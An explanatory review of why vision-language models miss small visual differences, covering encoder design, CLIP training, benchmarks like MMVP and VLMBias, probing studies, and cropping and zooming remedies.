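# Fine-grained visual perception failures in vision-language models: tests with single-attribute edits and near-identical candidates

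## How vision-language models process images, and what the two kinds of test measure

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use VLMs to answer questions about uploaded photographs. Many research papers call VLMs "multimodal large language models". VLMs can caption a holiday picture, transcribe a receipt or explain a chart, but they often miss a small change in an image, such as one leg added to a dog or one colour altered, or pick the wrong item from a row of lookalikes. The ability to see such small differences is usually called fine-grained visual perception.

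These failures matter when the right action depends on a small visual difference. A software agent has to compare the screen before and after clicking a button to know whether the click worked, and a shopping assistant has to find the jacket in the right shade among ten similar ones. Kim, Lee and Park (2026) add industrial inspection, medical imaging and aerial surveillance in *VLM-SubtleBench*, where the difference may be a slightly longer crack or a change between two X-rays of the same patient.

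### From pixels to an answer

A VLM might be given a photograph of a blue mug on a desk, with its handle on the left, and asked "On which side is the handle?" Most VLMs answer such questions using a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two, as described in the introductory textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026).

Before any of them runs, ordinary software shrinks the image if it exceeds a size limit. The limits vary widely between models. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, pads every picture to a square and resizes it to 336×336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models have higher limits, which depend on the version. Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* gives the example of a 3840×2160 image, which older versions receive at 1456×819 and versions from Claude 4.7 onward at 2576×1449.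 In that photograph, a chip 30 pixels wide in the mug's rim would shrink to about 11 pixels for the older versions and 20 for the newer ones. A separate cap on total area can shrink an image even if neither side is too long. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1075×1520 pixels, which the older versions process at 924×1307.

The newest models shrink images less. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6 Astra keeps an image's original dimensions by default, up to a very high limit, although its "high" detail setting still reduces a 2048×2048 image to 1600×1600. Anyone testing fine detail therefore needs to know which setting was used. Unlike the chip, the handle is large enough that a person could tell whether it is on the left or right in a thumbnail, so resolution alone cannot explain a wrong answer about it.

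Next, the system cuts the image into small squares called patches. A patch is 28×28 pixels for Claude, 32×32 for many OpenAI models and 14×14 for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. A simple layer turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vision encoder then processes the vectors together, and each one takes in information from the others. For example, the vector for a patch of plain blue ceramic comes to include information about the mug around it.

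Many models compress the patch vectors. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 turns an 896×896 image into a 64×64 grid of patches, or 4,096 vectors, and averages these down to a 16×16 grid of 256 visual tokens. Each token is the average of sixteen patch vectors and covers a square 56 pixels wide. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes milder compression in the open model Qwen3-VL, where a small neural network packs each 2×2 block of vectors into one token. Compression need not destroy a detail, since a vector can hold a lot of information, but it is one of the stages at which a chip in the rim could be lost.

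A projector, usually another small network, then converts the visual tokens into the format that the language model uses for words. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole chain compactly. With an image $x$, a question $q$, an encoder $E$, a projector $P$ and a language model $f$, the probability of an answer $a$ is

$$p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z; \mathrm{emb}(q)]), \qquad Z = P(E(x)),$$

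where $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ stands for the word vectors of the question and the square brackets mean that the two sequences simply follow one another. The language model treats the projected patches as if they were words, and it produces its answer one piece at a time.

In this formula, the image enters only through $Z$. If the encoder and projector give two photographs nearly the same vectors, the language model has almost nothing with which to tell them apart, however well it reasons. Some designs provide slightly more information, as Qwen3-VL does by also passing along vectors from three intermediate levels of its encoder, but the image still reaches the language model only through the encoder.

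Some recent models have no separate encoder. In Gemma 4 12B and NEO, a light layer feeds the pixel patches straight into the language model, which has to learn the encoder's work during its own training. To study the effect of this, *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measures how well a model predicts the text that accompanies an image when given the real image, the image with its patches shuffled, or a plain grey image. The gap between the shuffled and real images shows how much the model gets from the arrangement of the patches, which the paper calls layout information. The side a handle is on is layout information, because moving the handle leaves much the same patches in different places. In the small encoder-free models trained for the study, information that survives shuffling was present after the first billion training tokens, while layout information began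 near zero and grew slowly. The same language model got far more layout information from a pretrained encoder. Large released encoder-free models do much better than the small ones, and on document images their layout information overlaps the range of recent models with encoders.

### What caption matching teaches an encoder

Most encoders in today's VLMs descend from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each image, CLIP had to pick the matching text from 32,768 randomly chosen snippets (OpenAI's *CLIP*).

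An image encoder turns each image $i$ into a single vector $u_i$, and a text encoder turns each caption $j$ into a vector $v_j$. Their similarity is $S_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$, where $\tau$ is a scaling constant. For image $i$, training tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(S_{ii})}{\sum_j \exp(S_{ij})}.$$

This number is small when the image's own caption scores well above every other caption in the batch, the group of examples that the system processes together. A second term does the same for each caption, comparing its own image with the other images in the batch.

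If such a batch contains the mug with the caption "blue mug on a desk", nearly all the other captions will describe unrelated things such as dogs, bridges and birthday cakes. Once the image vector encodes "mug", "blue" and "desk", the loss is already close to its minimum. Encoding the side of the handle would lower it further only if the caption named the side and the batch also held a similar mug whose caption named the other side. Web captions rarely include such details. In *SuperCLIP*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched ten million of them and found 333 that mention both a man and a newspaper, of which 6 also specify whether the man is real or a statue. They found 219 that mention a bear and a river, of which 2 specify whether the bear is in or out of the water.

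Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, make a related argument about images with several captions. One person describes a scene as some boats and a red car, another as boats and a car on a street. Only the boats and the car appear in both captions, so an image vector that has to be close to both does best by keeping those and dropping "red" and "on a street". To test this, they added meaningless identifiers to images and their captions, which gave the models an easy way to match the two. Both a fine-tuned CLIP and a smaller model trained from scratch came to rely mainly on the identifiers and neglected much of the real content. Because the identifiers are artificial, the experiment doesn't measure how much detail CLIP loses on ordinary web data. It does show that a model can meet the training objective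 using only the features it needs to match images with captions.

Longer captions are a less effective remedy than one would expect. Zhao and colleagues report that CLIP got worse when detailed machine-written captions entirely replaced the original ones. *TIPSv2* (2026), which describes a newer encoder, suggests one reason is that very detailed captions make the matching task too easy. That encoder's training therefore alternates between detailed and simple captions. Developers could also use an encoder trained on images alone, such as DINOv3. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of this option, in which training converged slowly because the encoder's vectors had no prior connection to language. Encoders from the SigLIP family, which use a variant of CLIP's matching loss, remain the usual choice. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists them in Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and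 Molmo 2.

This is a reason to expect blind spots, but it doesn't prove they exist. CLIP's loss compares one vector per image, whereas a VLM receives a grid of patch vectors, which may retain details that the loss never rewarded. Many developers, including the Qwen Team, also continue training the encoder together with the language model on questions that do depend on detail. One therefore has to measure how much detail reaches the language model in a given VLM.

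### Why ordinary benchmarks hide the problem

Most tests of VLMs ask one question about one image, and a model can often answer it from the gist of the image. The answers to "What is on the desk?" and "What do people use this object for?" don't depend on which side the object's handle is on. Fu, Hu and colleagues, in *BLINK*, give the example of a question from a popular benchmark that asks why the hummingbird in a picture is called ruby-throated. A model only has to recognise a hummingbird and can answer the rest from general knowledge. They also replaced the images in such benchmarks with general captions, written without regard to the questions, and GPT-4 still performed well from the text alone. Some questions can be answered without even a caption, so Lee and colleagues also run each of their tests without the images.

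The same ambiguity affects training. Ge and colleagues followed one encoder-free model as its prediction error on text about document images fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats (the unit for this kind of error). Replacing the image with a grey rectangle never raised the error by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all of the improvement came from better modelling of language.

A test of fine-grained perception has to rule out these shortcuts, so it uses images that share the same gist but differ in a detail that determines the answer.

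### The edited mug and the shelf of mugs

One way to do this is a **single-attribute edit**, which changes exactly one visual property of an image. For example, the tester moves the handle in the photograph of the mug from left to right and leaves the colour, desk and lighting unchanged. The tester then asks the model "On which side is the handle?" about each version, in separate conversations. The correct answers are "left" for the original and "right" for the edited version.

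Scoring each image separately can mislead. Suppose a model has a prior, an expectation learned in training, that mug handles are on the right, and it answers "right" for every image. On ten pairs that each show the handle once on the left and once on the right, it gets 10 of 20 images correct and scores 50%, although the images had no influence on its answers. **Pair accuracy** is the share of pairs for which the model answers both images correctly, and this model's is 0%. A better model might get both images right in six pairs, one image in three pairs and neither in the last. Its accuracy per image is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its pair accuracy is 60%. Another measure, the collapse rate, is how often a model repeats its answer when the correct one has changed.

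These scores are hard to interpret without the **chance level**, the score that random guessing would give. With two possible answers, chance is 50% per image, and 25% per pair if the guesses are independent. The model with the fixed prior scores below chance on pairs, which distinguishes it from random guessing, because random guesses would sometimes differ between the two images.

The tester can also show both photographs together and ask whether anything differs. Including some identical pairs helps catch a model that reports differences where there are none. Suppose a test has 80 changed pairs and 20 identical ones. **Recall** is the share of changed pairs in which the model reports a change, so reporting 60 of the 80 gives 75%. **Specificity** is the share of identical pairs for which it correctly reports no difference, so 18 of the 20 gives 90%. Test results need to include both figures,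 because a model that answers "yes, something changed" to every pair has 100% recall and 0% specificity, but still has 80% overall accuracy with this mix of pairs.

The other way to test fine-grained perception is a search task. The tester shows the model the original mug and a **candidate pool**, the set of images from which the model must pick the target. The wrong candidates, called distractors, are near-identical mugs: one has its handle on the right, another a slightly darker glaze, a third a chipped rim. In a pool of eight, the chance level is 1/8, or 12.5%. Pool size changes what a score means, since 40% is below chance with two candidates but eight times the chance level with twenty. The similarity of the distractors matters at least as much. If the eight mugs were eight different colours, the test would be easy because a model could solve it from the gist alone.

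Finding a target among near-identical images requires more of a model than answering a question about one edited image, and the errors are harder to interpret. If a model picks the wrong mug from eight photographs, it may have missed the handle, or it may have detected the handle but matched it to the wrong photograph. Errors are easier to interpret if every distractor differs from the target in one recorded property, because a model that keeps choosing the mug with the handle on the right has a different problem from one that keeps choosing the mug with the darker glaze. Large pools may also require smaller photographs, since Anthropic applies a stricter limit on image dimensions when a request contains more than twenty images.

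## Image pairs that the vision encoder confuses: MMVP and the search for where detail is lost

A VLM can get the mug's handle wrong for two reasons. Its encoder may turn both photographs into nearly the same vectors, or the encoder may separate them but the language model doesn't use the difference. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argued that the encoder was the source of the problem, and later studies of these failures often return to its benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns).

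### Pairs that look alike to CLIP

If CLIP gives almost the same vector to two photographs that plainly differ, it must have encoded at least one of them ambiguously. To find such cases automatically, Tong and colleagues needed another judge of whether two images differ. They chose DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, which learns from images without captions. For both encoders they measured how close two image vectors $u$ and $v$ are by cosine similarity,

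$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They searched two large photo collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, and kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. In angles, the two CLIP vectors are less than about 18 degrees apart and the two DINOv2 vectors more than 53.

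The researchers then inspected these "CLIP-blind" pairs by hand to find the detail CLIP had missed, and wrote 300 simple questions for 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The images are unedited, so the two photographs in a pair can also differ in background, lighting and much else. When a model changes its answer between them, the cause may be one of these other differences.

The study scored models by pair accuracy, for which guessing gives 25%. In late 2023, GPT-4V scored 38.7%, and Gemini was the only other model above the guessing rate. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, and InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Google's Bard also scored below 25%. Four human volunteers answered 95.7% of individual questions correctly, which is a more lenient measure. Even if each of their mistakes fell in a different pair, their pair accuracy would be 91.4%, more than 52 points above GPT-4V's.

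Developers have since replaced all of these models several times, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still dispute the explanation. Tong and colleagues swapped the order of the answer options and relabelled them from letters to numbers, and GPT-4V's score barely changed (40.3% and 37.3%). They took this as a sign that the fault lay in the encoder and not in the language model. The test shows that GPT-4V wasn't simply picking the first option, but it isn't enough to support their conclusion, because a language model that mostly ignored the image would also repeat its answer when the options were reordered.

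### Nine patterns and a second encoder

Better evidence comes from testing CLIP by itself. Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the MMVP questions into nine patterns: the direction something faces, the presence of a feature, the state of an object (a flag blowing, wet ground), counts, relative position, colour, physical structure, text, and camera viewpoint. For each pattern, they collected 15 pairs of images with short descriptions, and counted a pair as correct only if a CLIP model matched both images to the right descriptions.

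OpenAI's original CLIP averaged 19.3%. The best of the newer variants, with more than twice as many parameters, reached 39.3%, and a model with five billion parameters scored 33.3%. Larger models and more data helped with colour and state, where some variants got at least two thirds of the pairs right, but no model scored above 26.7% on orientation. Larger input images didn't help. OpenAI's CLIP went from 19.3% to 20.0%, and the best variant dropped to 34.8%. One pair is worth 6.7 points within a pattern, so the figures for single patterns are rough.

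VLMs tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP. Across the nine patterns, the correlation with CLIP's scores was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP encoders. These models may have inherited the weakness from their encoders, but some patterns may also just be harder for any system. Scores for Bard and Gemini, whose encoders Google had not disclosed, correlated with CLIP's about as strongly (0.79 and 0.72), while GPT-4V's correlated weakly (0.31).

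If CLIP is the weak part, adding a second encoder should help, and the study tested two ways of doing so. The first added DINOv2 vectors to the CLIP vectors in a chosen ratio before the projector. At 75% DINOv2, the original LLaVA's MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but its instruction-following score fell from 81.8 to 75.8. The second kept both sets of tokens and alternated them in their spatial order, which raised LLaVA's MMVP score to 16.7% with no loss in instruction following. The same method raised LLaVA-1.5 from 24.7% to 28.0%, and to 31.3% with larger images, but lowered its score on reading text in photographs by a few points.

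Most of these gains are below the guessing rate of 25%, where a higher score may only mean that the model repeats its answer less often. With 150 pairs, a model that guessed would score within about 3.5 points of that rate two times in three, so 28.0% is hard to tell from luck. In the same experiments, changes outside the encoder raised the score more than DINOv2 did. With a CLIP encoder and 336×336 images, LLaVA scored 6.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. LLaVA-1.5 had a later language model and 665,000 second-stage training examples instead of 158,000. Here too, the gain may only reflect a move from repeating answers to guessing.

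The explanation that the vision encoder loses the detail is therefore strongest for orientation, counts, text and position, where CLIP fails even when tested alone. It is weaker for VLM errors as a whole, because the mining procedure, like CLIP's training, used only one vector per image.

### Reading the answer from the encoder

One can test whether a VLM has the information it needs by taking the answer from the encoder's vectors, without the language model. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hidden in plain sight* for six tasks from BLINK and two other benchmarks. The answers to these tasks depend on the image, not on background knowledge.

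In the matching tasks, one image has a dot on some point, such as the handle of a mug, and a second image has four dots labelled A to D. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the patch vector under the first dot and the vector under each of the other four, then chose the highest. This requires no training. To find the odd object among three or four images, they picked the image whose vector was least similar to the rest. To judge which of two boxed objects was closer to the camera, they did train a small network, on a separate dataset, to estimate depth from the encoder's vectors. They then asked VLMs built on the same encoders the same questions in words. The encoders had been frozen during VLM training, so the VLM and the direct method started from identical vectors.

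| Task | Chance | DINOv2 read directly | VLM with DINOv2 | CLIP read directly | VLM with CLIP | VLM with CLIP, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Same part on two objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Closer of two objects | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
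| Painting in the same style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Odd object out | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

In every row the VLM does worse than its own encoder. In most rows the VLM with CLIP does about as well as it would with a blank image, which suggests that its answers come largely from the language model's priors. The ranking of encoders also changes, since DINOv2 was the best on five of the six tasks when its features were read directly but didn't produce the best VLM on any of them. This is a reason to be careful about judging encoders by the VLMs built on them, which is partly how the field came to prefer CLIP and SigLIP.

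The researchers next looked for where the information was lost. They applied the same direct method to the image vectors at successive stages, through the projector and the layers of the language model, and found the information largely intact, with a few drops at the last layer. They also tried learned prompts, in case the VLMs had misinterpreted the questions, but these helped little. Finally, they fine-tuned one component at a time on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Tuning the language model helped most on nearly every task. It also corrected the model's bias toward certain answers and shifted its attention toward the dots.

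This does not necessarily refute the encoder explanation, because the two studies chose their material in opposite ways. Tong and colleagues kept only pairs that CLIP confuses, while Fu, Bonnen and colleagues used general perception tasks on which encoders were already known to do well. A VLM can lose detail in the encoder on some images and fail to use the detail the encoder keeps on others. Even in the table, the encoder does poorly in some rows. When the task is to match parts with the same function, comparing CLIP's features directly scores 29.5%, barely above chance, so the language model had little information to lose. The direct method also has an advantage the VLM lacks, because a researcher who knows the task specified which vectors to compare.

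The VLMs in that study date from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern has turned up in later ones. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that try to detect a target object and its colour, material or shape in a model's internal vectors. They estimate that the vectors still contained the evidence in 84.4% of a LLaVA model's errors and 70.0% of a Qwen model's. Because a probe can be wrong, they also derived conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a very different skill, judging how steeply a textured surface slants. Probes on four VLMs with different encoders traced the failure to the transition from vision to language.

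*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) tested a Qwen3.8 model on counting 6 to 20 small shapes in a strip covered by 10 visual tokens. A linear classifier could read the count from those tokens with 100% accuracy. The full VLM was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer than ten shapes, 27% of the time when there were ten, and never when there were more. As it counted, its attention moved along by roughly one token per number, and with too many shapes it got stuck on one column before the count was complete. In this test the encoder had kept the count, but the language model's way of counting could not extract it.

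A probe's success shows only that the information is present, though it may be faint or in a form the language model has never learned to use. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used a model's own deep-layer attention to locate the relevant region and masked the rest, which raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without training. This suggests that the signal is often strong enough to use.

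### Why the language model might not use what it gets

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, propose that the difficulty is one of translation. Write $v_X$ for an encoder's vector for a concept $X$ and $w_X$ for a language model's. They prove that a linear map can carry every $v_X$ to $w_X$ only if every linear relation among the vision vectors also holds among the language vectors:

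$$\sum_i a_i v_{X_i} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_i a_i w_{X_i} = 0.$$

If the encoder's vector for a zebra is the sum of "horse" and "stripes", the same sum has to work in the language model. In practice, many such relations don't carry over, because pictures and words hold different information. For example, the captions of two photographs of small birds on branches can have a similarity of 0.97 while the images have a similarity of −0.06.

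In one experiment, researchers built a LLaVA model from a vision encoder that could recognise pizzas and umbrellas and a language model that had learned the words, but removed every example of those and several other concepts from the paired training data. The model named the missing concepts in 21.5% of test images, against 87.3% for a model trained on the full data. The researchers also trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in how their vision encoders had been trained. Models whose encoder vectors were arranged more like the language model's scored higher on MMVP and three other benchmarks of simple visual failures, but the link was almost absent on two reasoning benchmarks.

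That last result is a correlation, and no experiment in the study repaired the misalignment to see whether the failures went away. The experiments also use LLaVA-style models, in which the vision encoder and language model are trained separately before a projector joins them. Still, the account covers failures that the others leave out, those involving details that an encoder separates but the paired training text rarely mentions, such as which side a handle is on. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) explores a related idea about details that have no name.

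The language model can also make up for a poor encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked part of the attention through which image vectors take in context from one another in three VLMs with CLIP encoders. The language model largely recovered the lost performance by adding more of that context itself. This makes it harder to use a weakness in CLIP to predict how a particular VLM will perform.

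### When the detail is smaller than a token

Low image resolution may be a simpler reason a model's answer stays the same after an image is edited. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) lists it alongside strong priors and training that never rewards a model for changing its answer.

The chip in the mug's rim is about 11 pixels wide in the image an older Claude model receives. It fills at most 15% of a 28×28 patch, and ordinary glaze fills the rest. The patch's first vector depends on every pixel, so the chip still changes it a little. It is unclear how much of that change remains in the encoder's output.

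*ResVision* tested Qwen3.8, a 2026 model whose visual tokens each cover 32×32 pixels, on two striped squares with the light and dark stripes exchanged. The stripe pattern repeated twice within each token. The cosine distance (one minus the similarity) between the two squares' vectors was 1.42 after the first layer and 0.07 in the final visual tokens. The latter is a similarity of 0.93, slightly below the 0.95 threshold for an MMVP pair.

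They also tried to reconstruct the original pixels from the vectors with a linear decoder, and called a pattern lost once the decoder explained less than half of its variation. By that standard, the full encoder keeps only patterns that repeat less than 0.77 times per token, or about once every 42 pixels. The pixels could hold patterns that repeat up to 16 times per token, and the step that merges four patches into one token would, on its own, have kept those up to 8.6, so most of the loss happens in the encoder's attention layers. A more powerful decoder might recover more. The count of shapes did survive in the same model, but the number of clearly drawn objects is a different kind of detail from fine texture.

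An error caused by low resolution can look like one caused by a prior. In one photograph, a shoe was edited to have four white stripes, in a logo 63 pixels wide that spans two tokens. The model answered three, as one might expect from a model that has seen thousands of three-striped shoes. When the researchers enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, the logo spanned eight tokens and the model answered four. Enlarging adds no information, so the original pixels already contained the evidence for four stripes. This is a single case, but it shows that a familiar wrong answer doesn't prove that the model could see the right one and overrode it.

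### What small objects need

*Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) separates the factors involved most carefully, using digits on white backgrounds. It first confirmed the general problem on two standard question sets, where accuracy was lower on the fifth of questions about the smallest objects than on the fifth about the largest, by up to 21.8 points for BLIP-2 and by 7 to 9 points for GPT-4V. But small objects in real photographs are also blurrier and sit among more clutter, so the study then tested how well five open models of the time read numbers under controlled conditions.

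Accuracy rose steeply with sharpness until the digits were about 8 pixels high, then levelled off at roughly the point where the researchers themselves could read them. When the researchers kept that sharpness and enlarged the digits by up to 5.5 times, the models mostly improved, although the larger images again contained no new information. The exception was Qwen-VL-Chat, which did about as well at every size. It had trained on 25 million text-reading examples, so training can remove this weakness.

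Adding up to nine other numbers to the image also made every model worse at reporting the one assigned to the letter *a*. Qwen-VL-Chat kept a perfect score on larger digits but lost 10 points on small ones. Most surprisingly, Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy varied by 58 points depending on where the number was in the image. Most models also read a number better when a vertical patch boundary cut through it than when it lay inside a single patch, presumably because two tokens then encoded it. The version published two years later, *Exploring Perceptual Limitations of Multimodal LLMs on Small Visual Objects* (2026), stresses that moving an object by a few pixels can cause a drastic drop in performance.

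These models are from 2023, and the sizes of the effects will have changed. The warning still applies to tests with edited images, because moving a mug's handle also changes where it falls on the patch grid, and that alone may change a model's answer.

### Enlarging, cropping and looking again

If small size causes the errors, showing the region larger should fix them. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) tested this by cropping images to the region that human annotators had marked. Accuracy on small text rose significantly, so small size was causing the errors.

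In practice nobody tells the model which region to look at, but it can often find the region itself. In *SEE*, Popa, Zhang and Dimitriadis (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B on V\*Bench, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs, and it got 41 wrong. When they asked it separately where to look, it drew a reasonably accurate box around the target in 20 of those 41 cases. In one photograph it gave the wrong colour for a glove that covered 0.009% of the image, although its box landed on the glove.

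Their method builds on this and requires no training. The model answers once and stops if it gives that answer a probability of at least 0.9. Otherwise it proposes up to three regions, answers again from an enlarged crop of each, and answers once more using its own transcript of any text in the image. All the answers then count in a vote, weighted by their probabilities. On V\*Bench this raised Qwen3.5-4B from 78.5% to 90.1%. Random crops of the same sizes lowered the score to 73.8%, so the gain came from the model's choice of where to look. Across five models and three benchmarks of small objects, average accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.2%, and the method turned between 2.1% and 4.7% of correct answers into wrong ones.

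Popa and colleagues describe this as hidden perception, but that is only half right, because a crop sends new pixels through the encoder, at full resolution or enlarged. The original vectors evidently contained the glove's location, but they may not have contained its colour, and success on the crop can't settle whether they did. Another result from the same study is better evidence of unused information. Letting Qwen3.5-4B reason at length before answering raised its average on the three benchmarks from 76.5% to 84.9% without adding any pixels. Combining reasoning with zooming raised it to 87.3%.

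Another option is to enlarge the whole image before the model sees it. *ResVision* chooses the factor from the image itself. It finds the frequency $f$, in repetitions per pixel, below which 90% of the image's fine variation lies, and scales the image by

$$s = \frac{32 f}{0.77},$$

within a limit on the number of tokens. A pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, or twice per token, needs an enlargement of about 2.6. Across 29 benchmarks this raised the average scores of four recent open models, among them Kimi-K3 and a Qwen3.8 model, by 0.73 to 2.66 points. That is a modest gain, and an average over so many kinds of task would hide a larger one on fine detail.

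Unlike enlarging the whole image, cropping can cut out what a detail has to be compared with. SEE's gains were smaller for questions about relations between objects, and in one failure the crop included only one of the two objects. A crop also doesn't show where the region is in the scene. *ResVision* gives the model the full image again alongside each crop, with the region marked, and scored 1.50 to 4.83 points above an existing zooming method.

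Training can give a model some of the benefit of cropping. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming v2*, used enlarged crops only to write and check questions, then trained models to answer those questions from the full image. Qwen3.5-4B's average score over 25 benchmarks rose from 49.4 to 54.8, and its fine-grained perception improved.

These remedies help little when the detail was large from the start. Low resolution explains errors about the chip in the rim, the fourth stripe and the distant glove, but not a wrong answer about which way a dog faces when it fills the frame. Larger images raised the original LLaVA's MMVP score by only half a point. When a model misses a large detail, either the encoder blurs the difference or the language model doesn't use it, and a probe on the model in question is the way to tell which.

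## Familiar things with one detail changed: "Vision language models are biased"

A VLM may also get a large, clear detail wrong because of a prior. It can say that a dog has four legs without counting them, since nearly every dog in its training data had four. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models on pictures where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Their benchmark, VLMBias, consists of pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, each paired with a neutral question such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

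For the animal pictures, OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers kept only pictures in which the extra leg was clear, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Image generators also altered the logos in pictures of cars from three brands and shoes from two. Code drew the images for the other five domains, so those edits are exact, whereas a generator that adds a leg can also change other parts of the picture. The benchmark has 1,392 images, counting each at three sizes of up to 1152 pixels on the longer side.

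The study tested five models from the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On a set of 66 unedited images, all five recognised every subject and gave every familiar count correctly. On VLMBias, their average accuracy was 17.05%.

| Domain | What the researchers changed | Images | Mean accuracy | Answers that match the expected one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
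| Animals | One leg added | 273 | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | One element changed, such as an added stripe | 207 | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 120 | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 84 | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | Half altered so that the true answer reverses | 396 | 50.9% | 49.1% |
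| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.4% | 43.5% |

Accuracy was 1.01% on birds and 2.50% on mammals. It was 17.57% on shoe logos but 0.44% on car logos, which take up much less of the picture. The overall average slightly overstates how well the models did, because the illusions are yes/no questions and half of them are unaltered. The models got 78.0% of the unaltered illusions right and 23.7% of the altered ones. Over the other six domains, which all require counting, the average was about 11%.

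The pictures are clear to people who have time to look. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 volunteers, who counted the legs correctly in 94% of edited pictures after looking for two seconds. With only a fifth of a second, they were correct on 50% and gave the usual number of legs in about a third of their answers, the same mistake the models make.

The models also did badly when they didn't have to count. They were right 25% of the time when asked whether an edited animal was "an animal with 4 legs", or when asked the equivalent question in the other domains, compared with 100% on the originals. When shown the original and edited animals side by side and asked if they had the same number of legs, the models correctly said no for only 12% of pairs.

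### Sight and resistance to a prior

A VLM that says the five-legged dog has four legs may have missed the fifth leg, or it may have detected the leg and still given the expected answer. An edit to a familiar object therefore tests both whether the model sees the change and whether it gives an answer that goes against its prior.

Neither the perfect score on the originals nor the share of answers that match the prior separates the two. The perfect score shows that the models recognise a puma and know how many legs pumas have, but a model could get that score without looking at the legs. The share of answers that match the prior would be high in either case.

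Testing a VLM on an unfamiliar object can help separate reliance on memory from a failure to count, because the model has no memorised answer for that object. If it counts five plain rectangles correctly but says that a five-legged dog has four legs, its problem is probably specific to dogs. If it miscounts the rectangles too, a prior about dogs can't be the whole explanation. The comparison isn't perfect, since rectangles are easier to tell apart than overlapping legs.

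Vo and colleagues tried this with LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. They trained a probe on the output of the model's vision encoder to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95.3% of the time. The full VLM was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. On pictures of four or five rectangles, the probe was right 99.4% of the time and the VLM 65.5%.

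They concluded that the encoder registers the extra leg and the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge. The gap between animals and rectangles supports this in part. But the model scored only 65.5% at telling four rectangles from five, where guessing gives 50%, so it has trouble turning what its encoder holds into a count even when no prior interferes. The probe's score on animals may also be too high. If the five-legged pictures went through one more round of editing than the four-legged ones, as they did in the main benchmark, the probe could have learned to detect traces of the editing.

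The patterned grids are also unfamiliar, since the researchers invented them. The number of dots or tally marks in each cell rises from one at the edge towards the middle, and a single cell breaks the rule. When asked about that cell, the larger models were right 22.4% of the time. In 43.5% of cases they gave the number that would fit the pattern, so an expectation can come from the rest of the picture as well as from training. The other 34.1% of answers were wrong in some other way, compared with 3.7% for animals. Many of these other errors on the grids are probably miscounts.

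*CountVideoBench* (2026) favours weak counting as the explanation. CLIP-family encoders get almost no practice with numbers from their training captions, and CLIP often fails to match a picture to "a photo of N objects" even when N is small. The same paper cites a test in which VLMs counted plain geometric shapes reliably as long as all the shapes were the same type. A general inability to count therefore can't fully explain the failures, but counting an animal's legs is harder than counting triangles.

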